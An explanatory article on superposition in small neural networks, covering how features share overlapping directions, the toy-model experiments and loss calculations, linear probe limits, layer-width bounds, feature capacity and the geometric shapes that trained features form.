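# Superposition in small neural networks: how concepts share directions, and what happens when they are forced apart

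## Features, directions and four meanings of "separate"

Superposition occurs when an artificial neural network stores several concepts along overlapping directions in the same set of numbers, and a later stage can still read each of them back. This lets the network work with more concepts than it has numbers. It also causes interference, which means that a concept that is present affects the readings of others that are absent. Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because it would explain why single parts of a network often respond to several unrelated things.

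Related ideas appeared in earlier work. *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candès, Romberg and Tao, 2004) helped to found compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries when most of those entries are zero. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the list of numbers a language program uses to represent an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of the lists that its senses (the garment, the drawn match) would have had as separate words. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detected cars. The next layer spread that neuron's signal over neurons that mostly detected dogs, and the paper called this spreading superposition.

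### Activations, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of m numbers, called its activations, where m is the layer's hidden width. Each position in the list is a neuron. We can treat the list as a vector h, which is a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French" or "contains a dog". Let fᵢ stand for the strength of feature i in a given input, with zero meaning that the feature is absent. The feature direction wᵢ is the vector that the layer adds to its activations when feature i is present, multiplied by fᵢ. With d features in all,

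h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

or h = Wf for short, where W is a matrix with m rows and d columns, and the columns are the feature directions.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that, in trained networks, properties of the input correspond to directions, and the activations are approximately the sum of the directions for the properties present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the hypothesis's popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) and distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is so loose that it is hard to see what would refute it. There is also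 no agreed definition of "feature", and Elhage and colleagues considered three without committing to any.

### Why only m directions can be orthogonal

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of length 1 it equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. The simplest way to read feature i from the activations is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If all feature directions have length 1, the result is

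wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all the other features j.

The first term is the strength we want to measure, and the rest is interference. If the directions are mutually orthogonal, every product wᵢ · wⱼ is zero and the reading is exact.

But a space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually orthogonal directions. To see why, suppose that a weighted sum of such directions is zero. Taking the dot product with any one of them removes all the other terms, so the weight on that one must be zero. No direction can therefore be a combination of the others, which means each needs its own dimension, and there are only m. This limit applies only to exact right angles. Olah and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

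### The two conditions for superposition

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with three colours in two dimensions. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). Each direction has length 1, and any two are 120° apart, with a dot product of −1/2.

For simplicity, suppose each colour is either absent or present at strength 1. A decoder is a rule that estimates the features from h. One that works here takes the dot product of h with each colour's direction and counts the colour as present if this score is above 1/4. When one colour is present, it scores 1 and the other two score −1/2. When two are present, they score 1/2 each and the absent one scores −1. The rule fails only when all three are present, because their directions cancel and h is the zero vector, as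 it is when no colour is present. If each colour appears independently with probability 1/20, this happens on average once in 8,000 inputs.

Intermediate strengths make the code more ambiguous. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and the other two colours at 0, lands on the same point as a salmon, with red at 1 and the other two at 2/3. Ivanitskiy and colleagues make each point represent a single combination again by allowing at most two active colours, which rules out salmon and white.

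The formal definition comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with (has a nonzero dot product with) that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder reads back every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε.

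The second condition uses the score R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Each feature must score at least 1 − ε. In the colour example, with activation probability p, the threshold rule scores 1 − p²/(1 − p) on every colour, or about 0.997 at p = 1/20.

How well a feature can be read depends heavily on which decoders are allowed. A linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant, never scores above 2/3 on the three colours, however rare they are. Prieto and colleagues call superposition non-linear when some decoder meets the tolerance but no linear one does. A linear decoder's failure to read a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing.

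Both conditions can hold when there are fewer features than dimensions. The important case is when there are more features than dimensions (d > m), and Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only for that case.

The superposition hypothesis is the empirical claim that trained networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions, along nearly orthogonal directions, and that they can do this because the features are sparse, each having a small activation probability p. Ivanitskiy and colleagues rank four quantities, each much larger than the one before: the features active at any moment, the neurons, the features in total, and the possible patterns of active features. Superposition compresses meaning in the sense that many meaningful features share few dimensions, and the layer can't distinguish certain combinations that seldom occur. The toy-model experiments showed that small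 networks can learn such codes in training.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was responding to some subtle quality common to all three, and found that it was not. Such a neuron is polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. Superposition explains polysemantic neurons because when a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

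Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with an example of two features and two neurons. The features first have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2). Both neurons now change when either feature changes, so both are polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is still 0 (−1/2 + 1/2). An input with strengths 3 and 1 gives activations of about 1.41 and 2.83, whose dot products with the two directions are exactly 3 and 1. The rotation changed only the angle between the features and the neuron axes, so the layer still holds two features in two dimensions, without interference or superposition.

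Whether a trained network learns a rotated code like this depends on the layer. Many layers apply a function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. This distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and makes features more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Word vectors have no privileged basis, because rotating them all and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow leaves the network's behavior unchanged. It is therefore unsurprising to find a mixture of features along any one axis of the word vectors.

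Even with a privileged basis, neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, suggests that training may stop at a good but untidy solution, that one neuron may stand for two features that usually occur together, or that the computation may require mixing features. For instance, a small ReLU network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)² and taking the difference, so its neurons respond to both x and y even though there are only two features to represent. Chan still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real networks, and concedes that he has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives there. Determining whether superposition is the cause in a given layer requires knowing the feature directions, which a count of meanings per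 neuron does not provide.

### Four ways to force things apart

If overlap causes interference, an obvious remedy is to train the network so that nothing overlaps. Researchers have tried this in several ways, often under the name "orthogonality", but they did not all constrain the same object, so a result about one kind of separation may not hold for another.

Orthogonal feature directions, where wᵢ · wⱼ = 0 for every pair of features, are the opposite of superposition. They remove interference from a linear reading and limit the layer to m features. They do not make single neurons easier to read, as the rotated code shows.

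Requiring one feature per neuron is stricter than requiring orthogonal features. If no neuron responds to more than one feature, then no two feature directions have a nonzero entry in the same position, so their dot product is zero. Fully monosemantic neurons therefore imply orthogonal features, but orthogonal features can still share neurons. If an experiment finds that making neurons monosemantic hurts performance, the cause may be the loss of superposition or only the alignment of features with the axes, and these two effects could differ greatly in size.

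"Orthogonal" means something different when it describes a weight matrix. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A layer that multiplies its input by Q rotates or reflects the whole space and leaves every dot product unchanged: (Qu) · (Qv) = u · v. The three colours, for example, still have overlaps of −1/2 after passing through the layer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify claims about representations by the transformations under which they stay true. Claims about angles between directions stay true under orthogonal maps but not under invertible linear maps in general. An orthogonal weight matrix therefore neither creates nor removes overlaps, so any existing superposition passes through unchanged.

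"Orthogonal" can also mislead when a matrix is not square, because it may refer to the rows. Written as a matrix, the colour code has the rows (1, −1/2, −1/2) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2). These rows have equal lengths and a dot product of zero, but every pair of columns, which are the feature directions, overlaps. A training penalty on the overlap between rows would be zero for this code, even though its features are still in superposition.

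Disentangled latent variables come from research on generative models, which are networks that learn to produce images or other data from a short list of internal numbers called latents. The aim is for each latent to control one underlying factor of the data, such as the lighting or the rotation of an object. Under the definition in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), each component captures a single factor, or at most a restricted subset of factors. Disentanglement concerns how the data vary as well as how the network arranges its internal space. Two factors can vary independently in the data while their directions overlap, and two features that nearly always occur together can have orthogonal directions.

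Disentanglement research also tends to address an easier problem. Chan observes that it almost always assumes a small number of important latent variables, generally far fewer than the model has dimensions. A method that works under that assumption finds the right axes for features that could have been orthogonal, which is the problem of the 45° rotation. When there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition in the latent space may even be a major reason why disentanglement has proved difficult.

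Published terms do not reliably distinguish these four meanings. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses "more monosemantic" as shorthand for less superposition and explicitly notes that it does not mean alignment with neurons. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses "disentanglement" to mean converting polysemantic signals into monosemantic components, including after training with the help of a second network. Doing it that way places no constraint on the original network.

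## How a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

Superposition is hard to demonstrate in a network trained on real text or images because nobody has a complete list of the network's features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own features and training a very small network to store them.

### The toy model

In the toy model, the input x is simply the list of d feature strengths, so xᵢ is what the previous section called fᵢ. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The features are independent and, in the main runs, share the same p. (The paper states sparsity as S = 1 − p, so its "90% sparsity" means p = 0.1.) The network has to pass x through a layer of only m numbers and rebuild it on the other side:

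1. The encoder computes h = Wx, where the columns of W are the feature directions. It has no bias and no activation function.
2. The decoder takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, adds a bias bᵢ to each result and applies a ReLU. The output is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), or x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).
3. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ: L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs.

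The d × d matrix WᵀW contains the dot products between all pairs of feature directions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and the other entries are the overlaps between different directions. If WᵀW were the identity matrix, the network would recover every feature exactly, but it cannot be the identity when d > m.

The decoder reuses the encoder's weights, so each feature has only one direction to inspect. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post about the paper, also justifies this choice by noting that Wᵀ would undo W perfectly if the directions were orthogonal and of length 1, so it should be a good decoder when they are nearly orthogonal. If the network does not store a feature, a positive bias lets it output the feature's average, the best constant guess. For a stored feature, a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference.

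Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version, identical except that it has no ReLU.

### What training produced

The first runs had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with importance Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature mattered 30% less than the one before. After training, the length of feature i's direction, wᵢ, is about 1 if the network stores the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's overlap score is the sum of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)² over all other features j, where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A score of 0 means the feature has a dimension to itself. A score of 1 or more means some group of other features can produce as strong a reading along its direction as the feature itself does.

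The linear network always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active (p = 1). As p fell and features were active less often, it began to store extra features along overlapping directions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, mostly in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important ones kept their own. At the lowest values of p, all the stored features overlapped, some of the overlaps were positive, and negative biases appeared.

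Runs with 80 features in 20 dimensions, where feature i had importance 0.9ⁱ, showed the same pattern at a larger scale. In a smaller demonstration with five features in two dimensions, the network stored two features when they were dense, four at p = 0.2 and all five at p = 0.1. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, replicated the basic results.

These runs show that ordinary training can find a superposed code when one is useful. They are weak evidence of how often that happens in larger networks, because Elhage and colleagues built sparse, independent features into the data.

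### Why a linear network gains nothing from overlap

Without the ReLU, the output is x′ = Ax + b, where A = WᵀW. Suppose that all features are independent and equally important, and that each has variance v. The best bias takes care of the averages, which leaves an expected loss of

v × (sum of the squared entries of I − A),

where I is the identity matrix. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short argument for inputs centred on zero that applies here too. The sum equals Σ(1 − λᵢ)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which A stretches space along its own axes. Because h has only m dimensions, at least d − m of these eigenvalues are zero, and each of them adds 1 to the sum. The loss is therefore at least v(d − m). Storing m features orthogonally and dropping the rest costs exactly that much.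 Sparsity enters only through v, which multiplies the loss of every code equally, so making the features rarer can't tip the balance towards sharing.

In a linear network, overlapping directions can at best match the loss from dropping features. For example, the previous section's three colours lie at 120° to one another in two dimensions. With directions of length 1, I − A has six entries of 1/2 and the loss is 1.5v, which is worse than the loss of v from dropping one colour. Multiplying all three directions by √(2/3) lowers the loss to exactly v, the same as dropping one colour. When importances differ, the linear network learns to represent the most important features, as the training runs showed.

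It is useful to split the same loss into diagonal and off-diagonal entries, as Elhage and colleagues do:

L ∼ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)², with the second sum over pairs i ≠ j.

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second is the penalty for interference. Because the overlaps are squared, an overlap of −1/2 adds as much to this penalty as one of +1/2.

### What the ReLU changes

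For the ReLU network, we can sort the inputs by how many features are active. When p is small enough, nearly all inputs have none or one. An input with none gives an error only if some bias is positive. If exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss added up over all choices of that feature is

L₁ = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)².

These are the same two sums as before, but the overlap is now inside a ReLU. With a zero bias, a negative overlap gives an absent feature a negative score, which the ReLU turns into 0, the correct answer. Negative interference therefore causes no error unless two features are active together. For any given pair, that happens with probability p², whereas each feature is active with probability p. This is why sparsity matters so much here, although it made no difference to the linear network.

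Functions that keep negative numbers can also provide this benefit. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with odd powers such as the cube, which leaves 1 unchanged but shrinks 0.1 to 0.001. They measured how much each code lowers the loss compared with always outputting zero. An orthogonal code lowers it by an amount proportional to pm. With the cube, when there are more than m³ features and p is below roughly 1/m³, the best overlapping code lowers it by an amount proportional to pm³, so its advantage over the orthogonal code grows as m². For denser features, their upper and lower bounds no longer match, and simulations with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions did not settle the question.

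### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and a layer that holds a single number. Each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. With W = [1, −1], the layer computes h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder is a ReLU with no bias, and it outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| Active features | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
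|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The expected loss from sharing is 2p². The orthogonal alternative stores the first feature exactly and always outputs the average, p, for the second. Its expected loss is the variance of the second feature, p(1 − p). Sharing is better when 2p² < p(1 − p), which means p < 1/3. At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 with the orthogonal alternative.

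Shi and colleagues analyze the same code but compare it with a weaker alternative, which outputs 0 for the dropped feature. This alternative has an expected loss of p, which moves the crossover from 1/3 to 1/2.

The crossover also depends on the decoder for the shared code. When h = 0, either both features are on or neither is, and the plain ReLU always answers "neither". The guess with the smallest squared error is the probability that both are on, q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For p below 1/2, the toy model can output this guess without spoiling its other answers if it sets both biases to q and shrinks the squared length of each direction to 1 − q. The loss is then

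2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This loss is lower than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2. At p = 1/3, where the plain ReLU only ties with the orthogonal code, the adjusted version has a loss of 0.178, compared with 0.222 for the other two. The 1/3 threshold is therefore specific to the plain ReLU decoder, and a better decoder can still lower the loss by sharing directions at higher values of p.

Two features can also share one dimension by having the same direction. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature toy model exactly, without biases, and reported that dense features of high importance can end up this way, both with weights near 1/√2. In the on/off case, W = [1/√2, 1/√2] makes each output half the number of active features. Both outputs are wrong by 1/2 when exactly one feature is on and correct otherwise, for an expected loss of p(1 − p). The orthogonal code with a bias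 has the same loss. Without a bias, it can only output 0 for the dropped feature, which raises its loss to p, so the shared direction is better.

### Three features in a plane

For three on/off features in two dimensions, we can use the 120° code again, this time with a plain ReLU decoder.

| Number active | Probability | Scores of active features | Scores of absent features | Squared error after ReLU |
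|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| 3 | p³ | 0 | – | 3 |

Multiplying the errors by their probabilities gives

3p²(1 − p)/2 + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

An orthogonal code stores two features and outputs the average for the third, so its loss is again p(1 − p). At p = 0.05 that is 0.0475, about 12 times the superposed code's loss of about 0.0039. Setting the two losses equal and dividing by p gives 3p² + 5p − 2 = 0, or (3p − 1)(p + 2) = 0, so the orthogonal code again has the lower loss once p exceeds 1/3.

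Here too, a better decoder exists. When two features are active, the plain ReLU identifies both correctly but halves their strengths, and at small p nearly all of its loss comes from these pairs. The previous section's threshold rule makes no errors on pairs, so its loss is only 3p³, or about 0.0004 at p = 0.05. This loss is lower than that of the orthogonal code up to p ≈ 0.43.

### What a negative bias buys and costs

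In these two codes, every overlap between different features is negative, but this becomes impossible with enough features. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m nonzero directions with no positive overlap between any two, and a pair of opposite directions along each axis reaches this limit. With more than 2m features, some active features must produce positive scores for absent ones, and a plain ReLU does not remove those scores.

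A negative bias subtracts a fixed amount from every score before the ReLU. If b = −0.1, a feature at full strength comes back too weak, so the network has to lengthen its directions to compensate. Elhage and colleagues saw trained networks do this. With a squared length of 1.1, a feature at strength 1 comes back as 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. If only one feature is active, the bias removes its interference with any feature whose direction has a cosine of up to about 0.09 with its own. But weaker features still come back too weak. Strength 0.5 comes back as 0.45, and anything below about 0.09 comes back as 0.

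Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a larger example, with 50 on/off features in 25 dimensions. They choose the directions so that every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7, which keeps the largest overlap in magnitude as small as possible for these sizes. On an input with six active features, all six score above 6/7 and no absent feature does. Adding a bias of −6/7 and applying a ReLU therefore leaves only those six nonzero. The remaining scores are too small, so the decoder multiplies them by 7/3. The results are still approximate, because with these overlaps the decoder can return 2/3, 4/3 or 2 for an active feature, but never exactly 1.

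This code can fail when six features are active. If an absent feature has positive overlaps with all six, it scores 6/7, while an active feature with negative overlaps with the other five scores only 2/7. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' exact criterion guarantees that the code gives the right answer for every combination of up to three active features. Many larger combinations also come out right, so estimates of how wide a layer must be depend heavily on whether they are based on the typical combination or the worst one.

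### What a linear probe misses

Researchers often test whether a layer contains a feature by fitting a linear decoder, known as a linear probe, to predict the feature's strength. In the two-feature code the only activation is h = x₁ − x₂. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with x₁ is v. The best linear prediction of x₁ therefore has

R² = v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2,

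whatever the value of p. The plain ReLU decoder scores 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. The probe's score stays at 1/2 while the feature becomes almost perfectly readable.

This cap applies to predicting a feature's strength. A probe that only detects whether the first feature is present can use a threshold, such as h > 1/2, and is wrong only when both features are active, which happens for one input in 400 at p = 0.05.

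### How wide a layer must be

The number of dimensions a layer needs to store d features, of which up to k can be active at once, depends on the decoder and on whether the decoder must handle every possible combination of active features or only a typical one.

| Decoder | What it must handle | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of k features | About k² log d is enough; nearly k² is necessary |
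| One linear map, then a bias and ReLU | Every combination of k on/off features | Nearly k² is still necessary |
| One linear map, random directions | One given combination, with high probability | About k log d is enough |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of k features | About k log(d/k) is enough |

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the bounds for every combination. They require one linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, for all inputs with at most k active features of strength between −1 and 1. If the overlap between any two feature directions is below ε/k, the total interference from k active features is less than ε. Random directions for d features have overlaps this small once the number of dimensions m is around k² log d/ε², so that width is sufficient.

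Garg and colleagues show that no other arrangement does much better. Their proof starts from the matrix of all readings, which must be close to the identity although its rank is at most m. A theorem of Noga Alon's implies that if m is too small, every sizeable group of features contains a pair with interference above ε/k. By a counting argument, some feature then has 2k others that interfere with it this strongly. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so activating them together causes an error larger than ε.

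Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid this limit. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the linear score before it must be higher on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. A threshold on that linear score would then detect the feature too, and the lower bound covers such thresholds. The worked examples are consistent with this because their losses are averages, which can be low even if the network fails on rare combinations of features.

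In the same analysis, Garg and colleagues construct codes in which one linear map reads every feature accurately even though the directions that store the features nearly coincide. This is possible because the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that stores it, as long as each reading direction is nearly orthogonal to the storing directions of the other features. Such codes need long vectors. If all storing and reading vectors must have lengths close to 1, accurate reading again requires nearly orthogonal storing directions, as in the toy model.

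Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows how much of the k² requirement comes from having to cover every combination of active features. The analysis fixes the set of k active features first and then draws the directions at random. In m dimensions, each overlap between two directions is typically about 1/√m in size and has a random sign, so k overlaps mostly cancel and add up to about √(k/m). In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to about k/√m. Keeping the total small therefore requires m to grow like k in the typical case and like k² in the worst case.

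For a million features, ten of them active, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 1,530 dimensions when there is no noise. Garg and colleagues' construction, which works for every combination of active features, needs about 25,800. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for the toy model's own decoder. With well-spread directions, it can identify up to about m/log d active features if they occur at random, but only about √m if it must succeed on every combination. Training minimises an average loss, so the typical case seems the better guide to what a network can learn. However, Vompa's result assumes random directions, which training does not produce.

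Sparse optimisation replaces the single linear map with a search. Among all the feature lists that would produce the observed h, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. With suitable feature directions, this recovers any combination of k active features out of d using a width of about k log(d/k), as compressed-sensing work by Candès, Romberg, Tao and others established. The 120° code's directions are not suitable, for instance, because no decoder can distinguish three equally active features from none. The search also takes more computation than the single linear step and ReLU that a network layer usually applies to its input.

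All these bounds assume that k is fixed, in which case a layer could store exponentially many features. In the toy model, k grows with the number of features, d, because on average pd of them are active. Elhage and colleagues substitute this into the compressed-sensing limit and find that accurate recovery needs a width at least on the order of d × p × log(1/p). For a given p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and how many features can share each dimension depends on how sparse they are.

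## How the available space is divided among features

When a layer has fewer dimensions than features, the network can learn to drop a given feature, store it along a direction that overlaps with those of other features, or give it a dimension to itself. In their first runs, Elhage and colleagues noticed that features seemed to switch abruptly between these outcomes, so they ran two smaller experiments to find the boundaries between them.

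### Where a feature changes its fate

The first experiment used the toy model with two features and one dimension. The first feature had importance 1, and the second feature's importance, I, ranged from 0.1 to 10. The activation probability p of both features ranged from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, which shows the outcome under each set of conditions.

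They compared this map with the exact losses of three codes written by hand. We can calculate such losses for the toy model, where feature strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, by using a plain ReLU for stored features and the best constant guess for a dropped one.

| Code | Second feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| W = [1, 0] | Dropped | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| W = [1, −1] | Shares the dimension | (1 + I)p²/6 |
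| W = [0, 1] | Has the dimension to itself | p/3 − p²/4 |

Sharing has the lowest loss when

2p/(4 − 5p) < I < (4 − 5p)/(2p).

At p = 0.4, this means an importance between 0.4 and 2.5. Below that range it is best to drop the second feature, and above it, to drop the first and give the dimension to the second. At p = 0.1, the range runs from about 0.06 to 17.5, which is wider than the range in the experiment. Above p = 4/7, no value of I makes sharing worthwhile. This crossover is higher than the 1/3 for the on/off features of the previous section because the error when both features are active depends on the weaker of the two, which is often small.

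At a boundary, two codes have the same loss, but their losses change at different rates as I or p varies. The best code therefore jumps from one to the other. The trained models showed the same sharp changes, except for a blurred area where the three regions meet. In Tom McGrath's exact solution of the two-feature model, the best weights in that area move smoothly between the hand-written codes, which explains the blur. He also found settings with two separate minima, so training can settle in the worse one.

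In the second experiment, Elhage and colleagues put three features in two dimensions and varied the importance of the third. They again found sharp boundaries, this time between four codes. Two of these drop a feature, and the other two store a pair of features in opposite directions and give the remaining feature its own dimension. They left out the 120° code, in which all three features share the plane. For rare on/off features, that code has a lower loss than a pair plus a separate feature (about 1.5p² against 2p²). When feature strengths are uniformly distributed, it has a higher loss (about 0.375p² against 0.333p²), so the omission probably matters little here.

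These boundaries are specific to the model. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated both diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions.

### Feature capacity

"Sharing" covers many arrangements, so it helps to measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this the feature's capacity:

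Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention, and a feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the 120° code, each has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

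Scherlis and colleagues also interpret capacity statistically. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between the feature's strength and its dot-product reading. This is why 1/2 and 2/3 appeared earlier as the best scores of linear decoders on these two codes. Capacity is a poor predictor of the scores of non-linear decoders, which can be much higher.

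The capacities in a layer add up to at most m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove this with the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ. We can choose perpendicular axes along which F only stretches, by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Axes with a factor of zero contain no part of any feature direction, so we can ignore them. Let uᵢₑ be the component of wᵢ along axis e. The definition of F then gives two facts:

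- The denominator of Cᵢ equals Σₑ λₑuᵢₑ².
- For each axis, the squared components of all the features add up to λₑ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Therefore

‖wᵢ‖⁴ = (Σₑ √λₑ uᵢₑ × uᵢₑ/√λₑ)² ≤ (Σₑ λₑuᵢₑ²)(Σₑ uᵢₑ²/λₑ).

Dividing by the first factor on the right gives Cᵢ ≤ Σₑ uᵢₑ²/λₑ. When we sum this bound over all features, each axis contributes λₑ/λₑ = 1, and there are at most m axes.

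A code can fall short of this limit. Two directions of length 1 in a plane, 45° apart, have capacities of 2/3 each, or 4/3 in total, although the limit in a plane is 2. Turning one until they are at right angles would remove the interference without reducing either feature's capacity. When d > m and the capacities already add up to m, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

### The pentagon and the least possible overlap

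Suppose five features in two dimensions have directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction has an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.309 with its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.809 with the other two directions. The squares of these overlaps are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the four squared overlaps add up to 1.5. Each feature therefore has capacity 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

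The total squared overlap is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, counting each pair once from either side. No other arrangement of five directions of length 1 in a plane has a smaller total. Shi and colleagues give the general bound: for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the total is at least

d(d − m)/m,

which is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5 here. The proof uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW. They add up to d, because every diagonal entry is 1, and at most m of them are nonzero. Their squares have the smallest possible sum, d²/m, when all m are equal. That sum is also the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW, and subtracting d for the diagonal leaves the bound. The only way to get below it is to shorten some directions or drop them.

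Under a related limit, the Welch bound, the largest single overlap must have an absolute value of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a code reaches this minimum only when all its overlaps have the same absolute value. The 120° code and the previous section's code for 50 features in 25 dimensions both reach it. For five features in a plane, the bound is 0.612, but no arrangement can reach it because five lines through a point always include two that are at most 36° apart. These two overlap by at least 0.809, the pentagon's value.

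### Plateaus and geometric shapes

Elhage and colleagues next trained models with 400 features in 30 dimensions, giving every feature the same importance and the same p. To estimate the number of dimensions per stored feature, they divided 30 by the sum of the squared lengths of the features' directions. As they varied p, this estimate stayed close to 1 over one wide range and then close to 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the features were arranged in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

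The capacities of individual features showed more plateaus. Apart from dropped features at 0, they clustered at fractions that match simple shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (two parallel squares, one twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

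Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of arranging electric charges on a sphere to minimise their energy. For five charges, the solution is a triangle around the equator plus one charge at each pole. Five features in three dimensions would have an average capacity of 3/5, but the runs showed no plateau at that value. The three features in the triangle appeared at 2/3 and the two at the poles appeared at 1/2, because the two groups lie in perpendicular subspaces and don't interfere.

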